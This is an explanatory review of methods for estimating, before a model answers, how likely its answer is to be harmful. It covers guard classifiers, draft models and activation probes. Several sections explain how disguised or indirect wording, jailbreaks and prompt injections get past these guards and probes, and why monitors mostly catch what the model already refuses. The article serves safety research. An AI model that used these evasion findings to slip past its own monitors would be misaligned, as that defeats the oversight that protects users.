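# Estimating the probability that a request leads to harm before an AI model answers

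## What is being predicted, and at what moment

Pre-generation harm forecasting means estimating how likely a language model's answer is to be harmful before the model writes it. Companies that run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already screen requests and answers for safety, usually with a yes-or-no result rather than a probability. When researchers discuss the risk of a request, they may mean any of at least four different probabilities, and an estimate that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

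### One request, many possible answers

A language model writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word. It begins by reading the request, which here means everything in front of it before it answers: the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any instructions from the operator (the business that built a product on the model). From this the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. If c is the request and x the finished answer, the probability of that answer is a product of these steps:

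p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) · …

An answer drawn in this way is called a sample. Two samples for the same request may share their first sentence and then diverge because of a single unlikely token. A request therefore has a distribution of possible answers, and the user sees only one sample from it.

The temperature setting controls how spread out that distribution is. If one token is nine times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is only three times as likely at temperature 2, and 81 times as likely at temperature 0.5. In general, a ratio of r at temperature 1 becomes r to the power 1/T at temperature T. High temperatures make writing more varied, but they also give more weight to answers that the model would otherwise rarely produce. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) worry about this in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, because on a dangerous request the rare answer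 may be the one that complies.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so in theory each request has only one answer. In practice answers still vary, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Any probability of harm therefore depends on how the model is run. Some developers now fix some of the settings themselves. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, its Claude Opus 5 model rejects any request that sets a temperature other than the default.

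### Refusals, judges and guard models

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the request asks. Because answers are sampled, a model can refuse a request on one draw and comply on the next. An answer can also fall between refusal and compliance. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sorts answers into refusals, partial answers that give limited information with warnings, and full compliance. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, names categories of request that call for "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is an answer that helps as far as it safely can.

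Counting harmful answers requires a judge, a person or program that reads each finished answer and labels it harmful or harmless. In research, the judge is now usually another language model working from a written criterion. We can write the judge as a function h(x; c) that equals 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, but the criteria differ between papers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) have their judge decide whether an answer complies with a malicious intent. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a judge that gives answers to dangerous requests one of five grades between 0 and 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. Lowering that threshold to 0.5 would leave the measured risk of each request the same or raise it,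 with no change in the model. Judges also make mistakes, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge.

A guard model is a separate classifier that scores a request, or a request together with its answer, for safety. A guard acts on live traffic, but the same program can also serve as a judge, which supplies labels for measurement. *Refusals and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes classifiers that can decline a request before the model produces anything or cut the answer off partway through. The developer then receives a code and often a category such as "cyber". A refusal can therefore come from the model or from a guard. This distinction matters for the arithmetic below because a guard lowers the chance that a harmful answer reaches the user without changing the model's own distribution of answers.

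### Four quantities

The simplest thing to predict is whether the request looks malicious. This is a judgement about its text and, as Mishra and colleagues stress, it is fixed before any system responds. A request to break into a neighbour's network looks equally bad whichever model receives it. Whether the model will help is a separate question, and measurements show only weak agreement between the two.

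Query risk is the probability that one sampled answer to a given request gets the label "harmful":

Q(c) = P(judge labels the answer harmful, given request c)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls Q(c) the elicitation probability and applies it to any behaviour a judge can recognise. Here it is the share of answers that would be harmful if the model answered the same request a very large number of times. It depends only on the request, the model, the sampling settings and the judge, so who is asking matters only as far as the request reveals it. If the judge counts all refusals as harmless, Q(c) can be no higher than the probability that the model does not refuse, but it may be much lower, because many answers that are not refusals are also harmless.

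Deployment risk concerns all the requests a model will receive. For n requests the expected number of harmful answers is the sum Q(c₁) + … + Q(cₙ), and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − Q(c₁)) · (1 − Q(c₂)) · … · (1 − Q(cₙ))

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. (They also track the highest query risk among the n requests, and the share of requests whose query risk exceeds some level.) Small probabilities add up quickly here. Angell and colleagues give the case of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number is one a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day works out at about 63%.

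Estimating deployment risk from query risk requires knowing, or guessing, what mix of requests will arrive. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) draw inputs at random, let the model always choose its most probable token, and estimate how often a particular token comes out. Only the inputs are random in their setup, whereas query risk fixes the request and only the answer is random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats forecasts for a whole deployment and estimates for one fixed request as complementary lines of work.

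Last comes real-world harm, meaning injury or loss that follows from an answer. Its relation to query risk is easiest to see if both are written as sums over all possible answers:

Q(c) = Σ p(x | c) · h(x; c)

R(c) = Σ p(x | c) · P(injury follows | x, c)

The two sums have the same form, but the second replaces the judge's 0 or 1 with the probability that somebody is harmed, averaged over everyone who might have sent the request. Developers can compute h for as many answers as their budget allows. They can rarely observe this probability, because it depends on what a person does after closing the chat window and on what that person already knew or could have looked up anyway.

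Consider the question "which common medicines are dangerous together?" Nothing in the wording is hostile, so a guard trained to detect malice would probably give it a low score, though one trained to detect signs of self-harm might score it higher because of the word "dangerous". Suppose the model nearly always replies with a list of well-known interactions and advice to ask a pharmacist. A judge that checks for compliance with a malicious intent will pass almost all of these answers, so query risk is close to 0. If a second judge checks whether the answer contains information that a person could use to hurt themselves, it will fail almost all of the same answers, and query risk is close to 1. People ask this kind of question so often that even the first judge will find some harmful answers across a whole deployment.

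None of this determines how much injury results. Most people who ask presumably want to avoid a bad combination, and a correct list protects them. A few may intend the opposite, and no one can tell the two groups apart from the text of the question. A refusal would satisfy either judge but leave the larger group without a warning they needed. Harm can also occur without malice, as when the model wrongly tells a worried parent that two medicines are safe together. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* classifies such mistakes, including incorrect medication dosages, as execution errors, separately from harmful instructions. A judge looking for malicious compliance has no reason to catch them. So query risk can be near 1 for a request that does almost no damage and near 0 for one that injures someone.

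### What "before generation" means

Strictly, a forecast comes before generation if the system makes it before any token of the answer exists. The system can base this forecast on the text of the request, any score a guard model gives the request, and the internal state of the answering model. The answering model has to process the whole request before it can produce its first token. This processing produces activations, which are long lists of numbers at each layer of the network. Howard and colleagues point out that the activations at the last token of the request are available as soon as the model finishes processing it. A small classifier trained on such activations is called a probe.

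Offline sampling also counts. A developer can sample thousands of answers to a request, have a judge label them, and store the harmful share as an estimate of Q(c). If a user later sends the same request, the estimate is available before the model generates any of its answer. But users seldom send exactly the request that the developer tested, so the developer has to use the stored estimate for similar requests, and how accurate it is for them is an empirical question.

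Forecasts that use the first few tokens are a boundary case. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal state after it has generated one token to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. Howard and colleagues let the model write a short opening with greedy decoding and check whether it reads like the start of a refusal. If it doesn't, they discard it and sample a fresh answer, so the user never sees the trial tokens. Their method targets the model's tendency to refuse, which is not the same as harm. Mishra and colleagues study classifiers that score the answer at intervals while the model is still writing it, which is monitoring during generation and falls outside the definition.

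Even one generated token changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose a model responds to a request with an apology and a refusal nine times out of ten, and half of its remaining answers are harmful. Before generation, the query risk is 5%. Once the opening is known, the risk for that particular answer is either close to 0 or 50%, and the original 5% is the average of the two, weighted by how often each opening occurs. When the answer is complete, the judge's label is 0 or 1 and there is nothing left to predict. A method that uses the first token therefore has an easier task than one that uses only the request, so comparing their accuracy directly favors the method that uses the token.

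Reasoning models also make it harder to say whether a forecast comes before the answer, because they write out a long chain of working first. A forecast made after the working but before the final answer technically meets the strict definition, although the model may already have generated thousands of tokens. Angell and colleagues note that a judge may assess the final answer alone or the entire output. If the judge assesses the entire output, the working is part of the sample, and the forecast comes too late to meet the strict definition.

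### Why anyone wants the forecast

One reason to predict harm before the model answers is to save money. A system that waits for the finished answer before deciding whether to withhold it incurs the full cost of generating that answer. On Anthropic's price list for Claude Opus 5, a million tokens of input cost $5 and a million tokens of output cost $25, and the model's reasoning is billed as output even when the customer never sees it. At those rates, a 500-token request costs a quarter of a cent to read, while 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer cost five cents to write. Prices are only a rough guide to what the developer spends, but the gap is wide. Stopping an answer halfway saves part of the money, but the user may already have read the first half. Forecasting from the request or the model's internal state avoids the cost of a full answer, but offline sampling may need thousands of complete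 answers to estimate the probability of harm for a single request.

Offline sampling can warn of failures that ordinary tests miss. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability μ is expected to occur once in every 1/μ ordinary trials. A tester who draws 1,000 answers to a request with a query risk of one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer, and may conclude that the request is safe. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. Simply counting harmful answers on a test set of that size cannot distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from a risk of zero. Better statistical methods can try to do so before deployment.

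A forecast can also help a system decide when to refuse. The usual rule is a refusal threshold, an estimated probability of harm above which the system declines to answer in full. A developer can set the threshold low for help with biological weapons and much higher for rude jokes, or send doubtful requests to a less capable model. Setting it low everywhere causes false refusals, in which the system turns down requests although answering them would have done no harm. Anthropic tells its customers that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-science work can both set off its classifiers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's statement of the values it wants its models to have, says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". If that is right, the rule should weigh the probability of real-world harm against the harm and lost benefit of refusing,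 whereas the probability a developer can estimate by sampling is query risk.

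## Malicious requests and harmful answers

The way to forecast harm with the least compute is to run a guard model on the request alone. This works only if the requests that look malicious are the ones that get harmful answers.

Mishra and colleagues tested that assumption. They collected 6,000 requests, already labelled malicious or benign, from four public datasets. Seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, answered every request once. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. It gave no clear label for 56 answers, which left 41,944 pairs of request and answer.

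In the datasets, 53% of the requests were labeled malicious. The judge rated 1,535 of the answers (3.66%) harmful. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model. Model size did not reliably predict this rate, since the largest Gemma model had a higher rate than the two smaller ones.

### Agreement beyond chance

The request label and the answer label matched on 50.46% of pairs. Raw agreement is hard to interpret when one label is rare, though. A program that called every answer harmless would match the judge on more than 96% of pairs and would be useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

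κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their overall rate of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In this corpus pₑ is 0.53 × 0.037 + 0.47 × 0.963, or about 0.47, so kappa is 0.06.

The request label does help predict whether an answer will be harmful. The published totals imply that about 97% of the harmful answers came from requests labelled malicious, so the label has high recall, which is the share of harmful answers it flags. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that led to harmful answers, is about 7%. A system that refused every request labelled malicious would block about 14 harmless answers for every harmful one.

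Part of the mismatch arises because the datasets define "malicious" differently. In one dataset, with 520 requests, it means a harmful instruction, while in two others it means prompt injection, text that tries to make a model abandon its operator's instructions. An injection might get a customer-service assistant to write a poem, and a judge looking for harmful compliance would reasonably mark the poem as harmless. Injections make up 84% of the malicious requests in the corpus, so the low precision mostly reflects how models respond to injections.

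*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) avoids this problem by grading requests and answers on the same scale, from safe to high severity. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 requests about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, collected answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with content filters off, and graded them all. Precision is still poor when the definitions match. If any request graded above safe counts as an alarm, recall is 77% and precision is 13%.

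The alarm missed 32 harmful answers, all to requests the annotators had graded safe. None of the 32 reached high severity, and 29 were at the lowest harmful grade. One request was a neutral sentence about the thumbscrew, an early modern torture instrument. The model explained how the device crushed fingers, and the annotators graded the answer as medium violence, though many people would consider it historical information. On this evidence, a filter that checks only the request misses mostly mild cases, and its larger fault is refusing too much.

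### The same request to different models

Mishra and colleagues' corpus also shows that a guard loses useful information if it ignores which model will answer. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful answer to 509 of the 6,000 requests. Exactly one model failed on 159 of these, and all seven failed on only 18. Failures clustered partly by model family. All three Gemma models failed on 43 requests where no other model did.

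A guard that blocked exactly those 509 requests would catch every harmful answer. But it would block each request for all seven models, when on average only three of them answer it harmfully, so its precision would be 43%. To do better at full recall, a guard needs information about the model it protects.

Some of the variation between models may be due to chance, because each model answered only once. If a request had a query risk of 50% on all seven models, all seven would fail together only once in 128 tries. The figure of 18 therefore probably understates how many requests are dangerous for every model. Still, models do differ in what they decline. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), a study of probes by a separate group, compared refusals across 15 models, and every pair of models disagreed on at least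 115 requests.

### What a classifier gains from the answer

Dataset labels are crude, and a trained classifier might detect information in a request that the labels don't capture. Mishra and colleagues made five classifiers by fine-tuning existing programs (training them further) on their labeled corpus of requests paired with finished answers. They then tested each classifier on 6,998 new pairs, once with the answer and once without it.

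They compared the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives each pair a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more harmful answers but raises more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall for every cutoff gives the curve, and the area under it summarises the classifier's performance in one number. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, while random scores give roughly the base rate, which is 0.036 here. AUPRC depends only on how well the classifier ranks the pairs, so a high value does not mean that its scores are accurate probabilities.

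| Fine-tuned classifier | AUPRC, request only | AUPRC, with answer | Precision, request only | Precision, with answer | Recall, request only | Recall, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.755 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 | 0.667 | 0.751 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.759 |
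| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 | 0.614 | 0.715 |

Four of the five fine-tuned guards do far better than chance from the request alone. Seeing the answer as well raises their AUPRC by 0.19 to 0.31. Before fine-tuning, the same four scored between 0.04 and 0.30 without the answer, so off-the-shelf guards did poorly on this corpus in large part because they were trained on other definitions of harm.

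With the request alone, these four have a precision close to 0.47. The DeBERTa classifier, for example, flags roughly 327 pairs in the test set, of which 152 have harmful answers and 175 do not, and it misses 97 of the about 249 harmful answers. If it were used to block requests, more than half of the people blocked would otherwise have received a harmless answer. They would lose the model's help or, if the model was going to refuse anyway, at most an explanation or a safer suggestion. The judge's label counts both kinds of answer as harmless, so the corpus cannot show how many of the 175 were refusals.

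Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where malicious requests are much rarer. The 175 false alarms are 2.6% of the harmless pairs in the test. If that rate and the recall stayed the same but only one answer in 1,000 was harmful, about 2% of the alarms would be correct. But the false alarm rate might well fall, since most everyday requests don't resemble attacks.

These results do not show how good a request-only forecast can be, because all five classifiers were trained with answers and then tested without them. Llama Guard 3 was the best of the five with the answer but the worst without it, so it had evidently come to depend on the answer. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on requests alone might do better, but they did not train one. They also used only single-turn requests and no closed or frontier models.

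A guard is useful only when it stops a request the model would have answered. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, drew eight answers from Google's Gemma-4-31B to each of 647 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if any of the eight complied. Four guards that read only the request, each set to flag 1% of ordinary requests, caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes this to guard and model both relying on how bluntly a request states its aim, so they tend to miss the same ones. Training can partly fix this. One guard's recall on the requests the model answered rose from 24% to 89% after it was trained on harmful and harmless requests at several levels of directness.

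### How reliable the answer labels are

All these comparisons treat the label on the answer as the truth. Mishra and colleagues checked their machine judge by having two people label 1,050 of the pairs. The two people agreed on 92.6% of them (kappa 0.66). The judge agreed with one person on 95.4% (kappa 0.83) and with the other on 92.6% (kappa 0.67), so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The request labels agreed poorly with both people, with kappas of 0.24 and 0.17. The gap between requests and answers is therefore real, since it also appears when people label the answers.

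The count of harmful answers is less reliable. If we take the first person's labels as correct, the judge wrongly flagged about 25 of 889 harmless answers, or 2.8%. The same error rate across the corpus would produce more than 1,100 false labels, which is most of the 1,535 answers the judge labeled harmful. The real number of false labels is probably much smaller. The judge labeled 15.5% of the checked answers harmful but only 3.66% of the whole corpus, so the corpus must contain a larger share of plain refusals and other easy cases. Still, when harm is this rare, the judge's estimate of the rate of harm can be badly wrong even if it agrees with people 95% of the time.

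*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to 1,040 answers that two models gave under attack. All eight judged 918 of the attacks unsuccessful and 10 successful. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that people had labelled as successful attacks. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.81 for a language model given written criteria to 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation classifier. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), agreement between seven safety judges was only about 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

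Judges do worst on answers produced by attacks that exploit them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one automatic judge flagged 6,642 answers as harmful, and people agreed on only 1,437 of them (22%). Some of the attacks generate many answers and keep the one a judge scores as most harmful, which selects for the judge's mistakes, so 78% is not an error rate to expect in normal use. The paper also has no human labels for answers the judge passed, so it doesn't measure how many harmful answers the judge missed.

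Grading answers also seems harder than grading requests. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, its precision fell from 82% on requests to 23% on answers, and its recall fell from 92% to 48%. Harmful answers were rarer than harmful requests in their data, which by itself lowers precision but does not explain the lower recall. Many of the false positives were educational or explanatory answers that contained alarming words.

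### Letting a small model answer first

If the answer holds information that the request lacks, a developer could generate a cheap imitation of the answer and inspect that. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, built such a system to stop jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safety training. It works as follows:

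1. The request goes to a draft model with about 130 million parameters, roughly 500 times smaller than the largest models it protects.
2. The draft model writes 20 answers.
3. A guard, Llama Guard 2, reads the request together with each draft and labels it safe or unsafe. A refusal by the draft model also counts as a sign of harm.
4. If more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe (four or more of the 20), the system refuses the request. Otherwise it discards the drafts and runs the large model.

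In effect, the system estimates the draft model's query risk from 20 samples and uses it in place of the large model's.

Cai and colleagues compared this with the same guard reading only the request, and with the guard reading the large model's finished answer. Their main measure is the miss rate, the share of attack requests that get past the safeguard. Against one type of attack on Llama-3-70B, the request-only guard missed 28%. Averaged over two automated attack methods and three large models, the drafts reduced the miss rate by 32% relative to the request-only guard. The reduction was 57% for one attack method and under 8% for the other.

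Compared with the guard that read the real answer, the average reduction was 17%, with a standard deviation of 45%. Such a wide spread around a small average implies that the drafts did worse than the real answer for some combinations of attack and model. The gain in speed was more dependable. The drafts took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to stop an attack, while waiting for a full answer took up to 334 seconds with one of the large models on the researchers' hardware.

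In this experiment, a miss is any attack request that gets through, whether or not the large model would have complied. The miss rate therefore measures how well the system detects attacks, not how well it predicts harmful answers.

The system was right on 98% of benign requests, the same as the guard alone. At a million benign requests a day, that would mean 20,000 false refusals. The paper's sensitivity analysis reports 95% at a slightly more permissive threshold, which is odd because a more permissive threshold should produce fewer false refusals. The benign requests were also easy, covering writing, reasoning and general knowledge. A question about dangerous combinations of medicines is a harder test because a draft model could list the combinations and the guard could flag the list.

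### When one model's failures predict another's

The draft method needs the small model to fail on the same requests as the large one. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides the best evidence that models share failures. It compared 20 open models in pairs. When two models had similar internal representations of ordinary requests, an attack's strength against one was always a good predictor of its success against the other. For dissimilar pairs, the accuracy of this prediction varied. This is consistent with the 43 requests on which only the Gemma models failed, and it suggests choosing a draft model from the same family as the large one.

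Cai and colleagues' most useful draft models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, were easy to provoke into giving harmful answers, though they were not closely related to the models they protected. Two models from the newer SmolLM2 series, one of them the same size as SmolLM-135M, gave harmful answers to far fewer of the attacks. Sharing was also more common for hacking and violence than for fraud or illegal drugs.

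This suggests that the drafts work for a different reason. A draft model that complies with nearly anything makes the purpose of a request easier for the guard to recognise, which helps when an attack disguises that purpose. But the draft is weak evidence of whether the large model would have complied, so the method is likely to repeat the main fault of request labels and block many requests that the large model would have handled safely.

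A tiny model also cannot anticipate some harmful answers. It may be unable to answer a difficult technical request competently, so its drafts look harmless even though the large model's answer could be harmful. When the harm comes from a mistake, such as a wrong dose, the tiny model will probably make different mistakes from the large one. An attacker who knew about the draft model could also look for requests that affect only the large model. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the models divide text into different tokens, but they report no experiment on it.

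Similar models are a better guide to how often a new model will fail overall. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, mapped 79 models by how similar their answers were. They could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with an AUPRC of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 by chance, using a new model's position on the map and its results on 50 test requests instead of the full 2,622. This helps a developer decide which model to test first, but it does not identify the requests on which that model will fail.

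### Learning from one model's own answers

A more direct approach is to train the predictor on how the protected model answered. Wang and colleagues did this with *ForeSight*, their first-token predictor, using an external evaluator's labels for the same model's finished answers.

*ProbGuard* (2026) extends the idea by treating the outcome as a probability. The researchers sample many continuations from the same model at a given point in an answer, judge each one, and use the unsafe share as the number to predict. Before the first token, that share would estimate query risk. However, both methods start from an answer that has already begun.

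*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a way to get a forecast from the model itself before it answers. The researchers show it a request and ask whether it would refuse, how confident it is and how harmful the request seems. They then give it the same request in a fresh conversation and compare its prediction with what it does. Their 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, range from plainly safe to plainly harmful. They check only whether the model refuses, not whether harm results.

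Mishra and colleagues' experiment lacked a predictor that reads only the request and learns from repeated answers by the one model it protects, and none of these is such a predictor. Repeated answers matter because a single answer gives a noisy training label. If a request has a query risk of 10%, its one sampled answer will be labelled harmless nine times out of ten, and the predictor will then learn that the request is safe unless it is trained on many similar ones. Sampling each request 20 times gives a much better training target but requires generating and judging 20 times as many answers.

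## What the model's internal state shows before it answers

A predictor that reads only the text of a request has to learn from examples how the protected model tends to respond. Reading the model's activations may make this easier to predict, because the model computes its first token directly from them.

### How a probe works

A model with eight billion parameters typically turns each token into a list of about 4,000 numbers and revises the list at each of some 30 layers. It draws on earlier tokens as it does so but never on later ones, so only the last token's list can reflect the whole request. A probe takes this list, the activation vector h, from one layer and computes

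score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each weight times its corresponding number. The constant b shifts the total up or down. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels on a set of example requests, but leaves the model unchanged. Although the score looks like a probability, the formula does not guarantee that it is calibrated on new requests.

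"The last token" can mean the last token of the user's words or the last of the few fixed formatting tokens that chat software adds after them to mark where the answer begins. Which of the two a probe reads matters a great deal.

The labels determine what the probe predicts. Researchers have trained probes to predict whether a request is malicious, whether the model will refuse it, and whether the answer will be harmful. Only the last corresponds to query risk. The three are hard to tell apart on ordinary test sets because well-trained models refuse most malicious requests and answer most others. The differences show up on harder requests. In their study of probes, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar audited 135 replies to harmful requests that a simple phrase search had counted as answers rather than refusals. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused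 in words the search didn't cover.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models have separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal, so a probe for one may not measure the other. They looked at harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. The accepted harmful requests had activations close to those of other harmful requests at the last token of the user's words, but closer to those of other accepted requests at the last formatting token.

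Zhao and colleagues also tested the signals by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. They gave the model a harmless request, then asked whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though it makes a model refuse harmless requests. *HARC* (2026) likewise treats the two directions as separable, and fine-tunes models to couple them.

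This suggested a way to catch requests that the model wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activations at the last token of the user's words are closer to the average for known harmful requests or for known harmless ones. On one model, Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

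Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar repeated the test on 15 open models. For each pair of models, they took the requests that one refused and the other answered, and checked whether each model's score was higher on the requests it refused. Their statistic is 0 if the scores reflect only the request, and 1 if each score perfectly follows its own model's decision. Latent Guard got 0.04 at the last token of the user's words and 0.23 at the last formatting token, so the two positions do carry different signals.

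The researchers also tested detection on requests whose wording made harmful ones look harmless or harmless ones look harmful. The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. With the same number of false alarms, Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful requests at the last formatting token, but its signal there largely matched the model's own decision to refuse. The signal at the user's last token was more independent of that decision and caught only 23%, fewer than the model refused. Across 38 probes and variants, every one that beat the model's refusals at detection also tracked them.

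Each signal can be wrong, as one harmless request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay shows. Llama-3-8B answered the request, but Latent Guard raised a false alarm at the user's last token only, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm that matched the refusal, at the last formatting token only.

A refusal probe helps forecast harm mainly when its signal is strong. A strong signal implies a low query risk if the judge counts refusals as harmless, but a weak signal can come from either an ordinary cooking question or a dangerous request that the model would answer.

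Even the harm signal may not be independent of whether the model refuses. Karne compared blunt and indirect versions of the same harmful requests, and found 344 that Gemma-4-31B refused when the wording was blunt but answered when it was indirect. For these requests, the indirect wording lowered the harm signal by 3.8 times its standard deviation among benign requests. Two probes and a rebuilt Latent Guard caught 66% to 71% of the indirect requests that the model refused, but only 21% to 24% of those it answered. Steering experiments show that harm and refusal are different directions, but the same change of wording could still weaken both.

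### Evidence in earlier tokens

A probe at the last token also depends on the relevant information reaching that token. Doda (2026) tested this in *Before the Last Token* on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, which uses a last-token probe to decide whether to switch on a component that refuses. Doda trained them only on plainly worded harmful requests and benign ones.

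Doda then tested them on new harmful requests, on 900 versions of such requests surrounded by text meant to disguise or excuse the harmful request, and on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. The table also includes results for a second method, described below, that uses the sequence of tokens.

| Model | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Benign requests flagged | Disguised requests caught, token sequence | Benign requests flagged, token sequence |
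|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The last-token probes missed 13% to 36% of the disguised requests and flagged 23% to 36% of the benign ones. Making the probes larger didn't reliably help. Each probe's first step compresses the activations to 64 numbers. Raising this to 1,024 improved detection from 72% to 78% on Llama but lowered it from 64% to 56% on OLMo3.

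When the probes missed a disguised request, they had often given a high score earlier in it. Doda could locate the original harmful wording in 279 of the 696 disguised requests that the probes missed. In all 279, the same probe scored high somewhere in that wording and low at the last token. On Llama, the average score fell from 0.998 to 0.174.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the request flagged every disguised request, but also every benign one. Doda instead fitted two hidden Markov models (statistical models of sequences), one to the activations of plain harmful requests and the other to those of benign requests. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities the two models assign to the whole sequence, divided by its length. This method caught most of what the last-token probe had missed and raised fewer false alarms.

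Doda presents the sequence method as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. In the test, all the disguised requests were harmful and none of the benign ones were disguised, so a method that only reacted to the disguise would also score well. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar included harmless requests with the same kind of disguise. Latent Guard's two error rates, the share of harmful requests it missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged, added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, where random guessing would give 1.

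Reading more tokens also does little when a request never states its aim. Karne's probe that could weigh every token of the request caught 22% of the indirect requests that the model answered, compared with 21% for the probe that read only the last token. Doda's labels describe requests, so the experiment does not show how often the three models would have given a harmful answer.

### One token into the answer

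*ForeSight*, the first-token predictor, does train on answers. The target model writes a complete answer to each request, and three judge models label it. The researchers keep only the answers on which all three agree. The predictor then works from the activations just after the first token:

1. A simple classifier at each layer identifies which activations help to predict the label.
2. The method keeps the most useful ones and averages those that rise and fall together. For Llama-3.1-8B this reduces 92,160 numbers to 648.
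3. A small neural network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a prediction of harm.

ForeSight's accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 65% to 88% across five datasets. The paper also reports F1, which combines precision and recall, and its figures are consistent with an average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. By F1, ForeSight beat every alternative on four of the five datasets for Llama and on all five for Qwen3-8B.

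Some of the Qwen3-8B results rest on very few harmful answers. On one dataset, ForeSight reached an F1 of 83, against 57 for the best alternative, Llama Guard 3. The published scores imply that this test set held 94 answers, only one of them harmful. Both systems caught it, but ForeSight raised one false alarm and Llama Guard 3 raised nine. That difference is real, but a test with one harmful answer gives almost no information about how many ForeSight would miss.

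The experiments don't show how much information the first token adds to the request. The researchers trained their classifier on the model's state after the first token, then found that it was less accurate on the state before any token. Classifiers usually do worse on kinds of input they weren't trained on, so the drop may have little to do with how much information the earlier state contains. A fair comparison would train a second classifier on that state. The first token should add less with greedy decoding, where the request already determines it.

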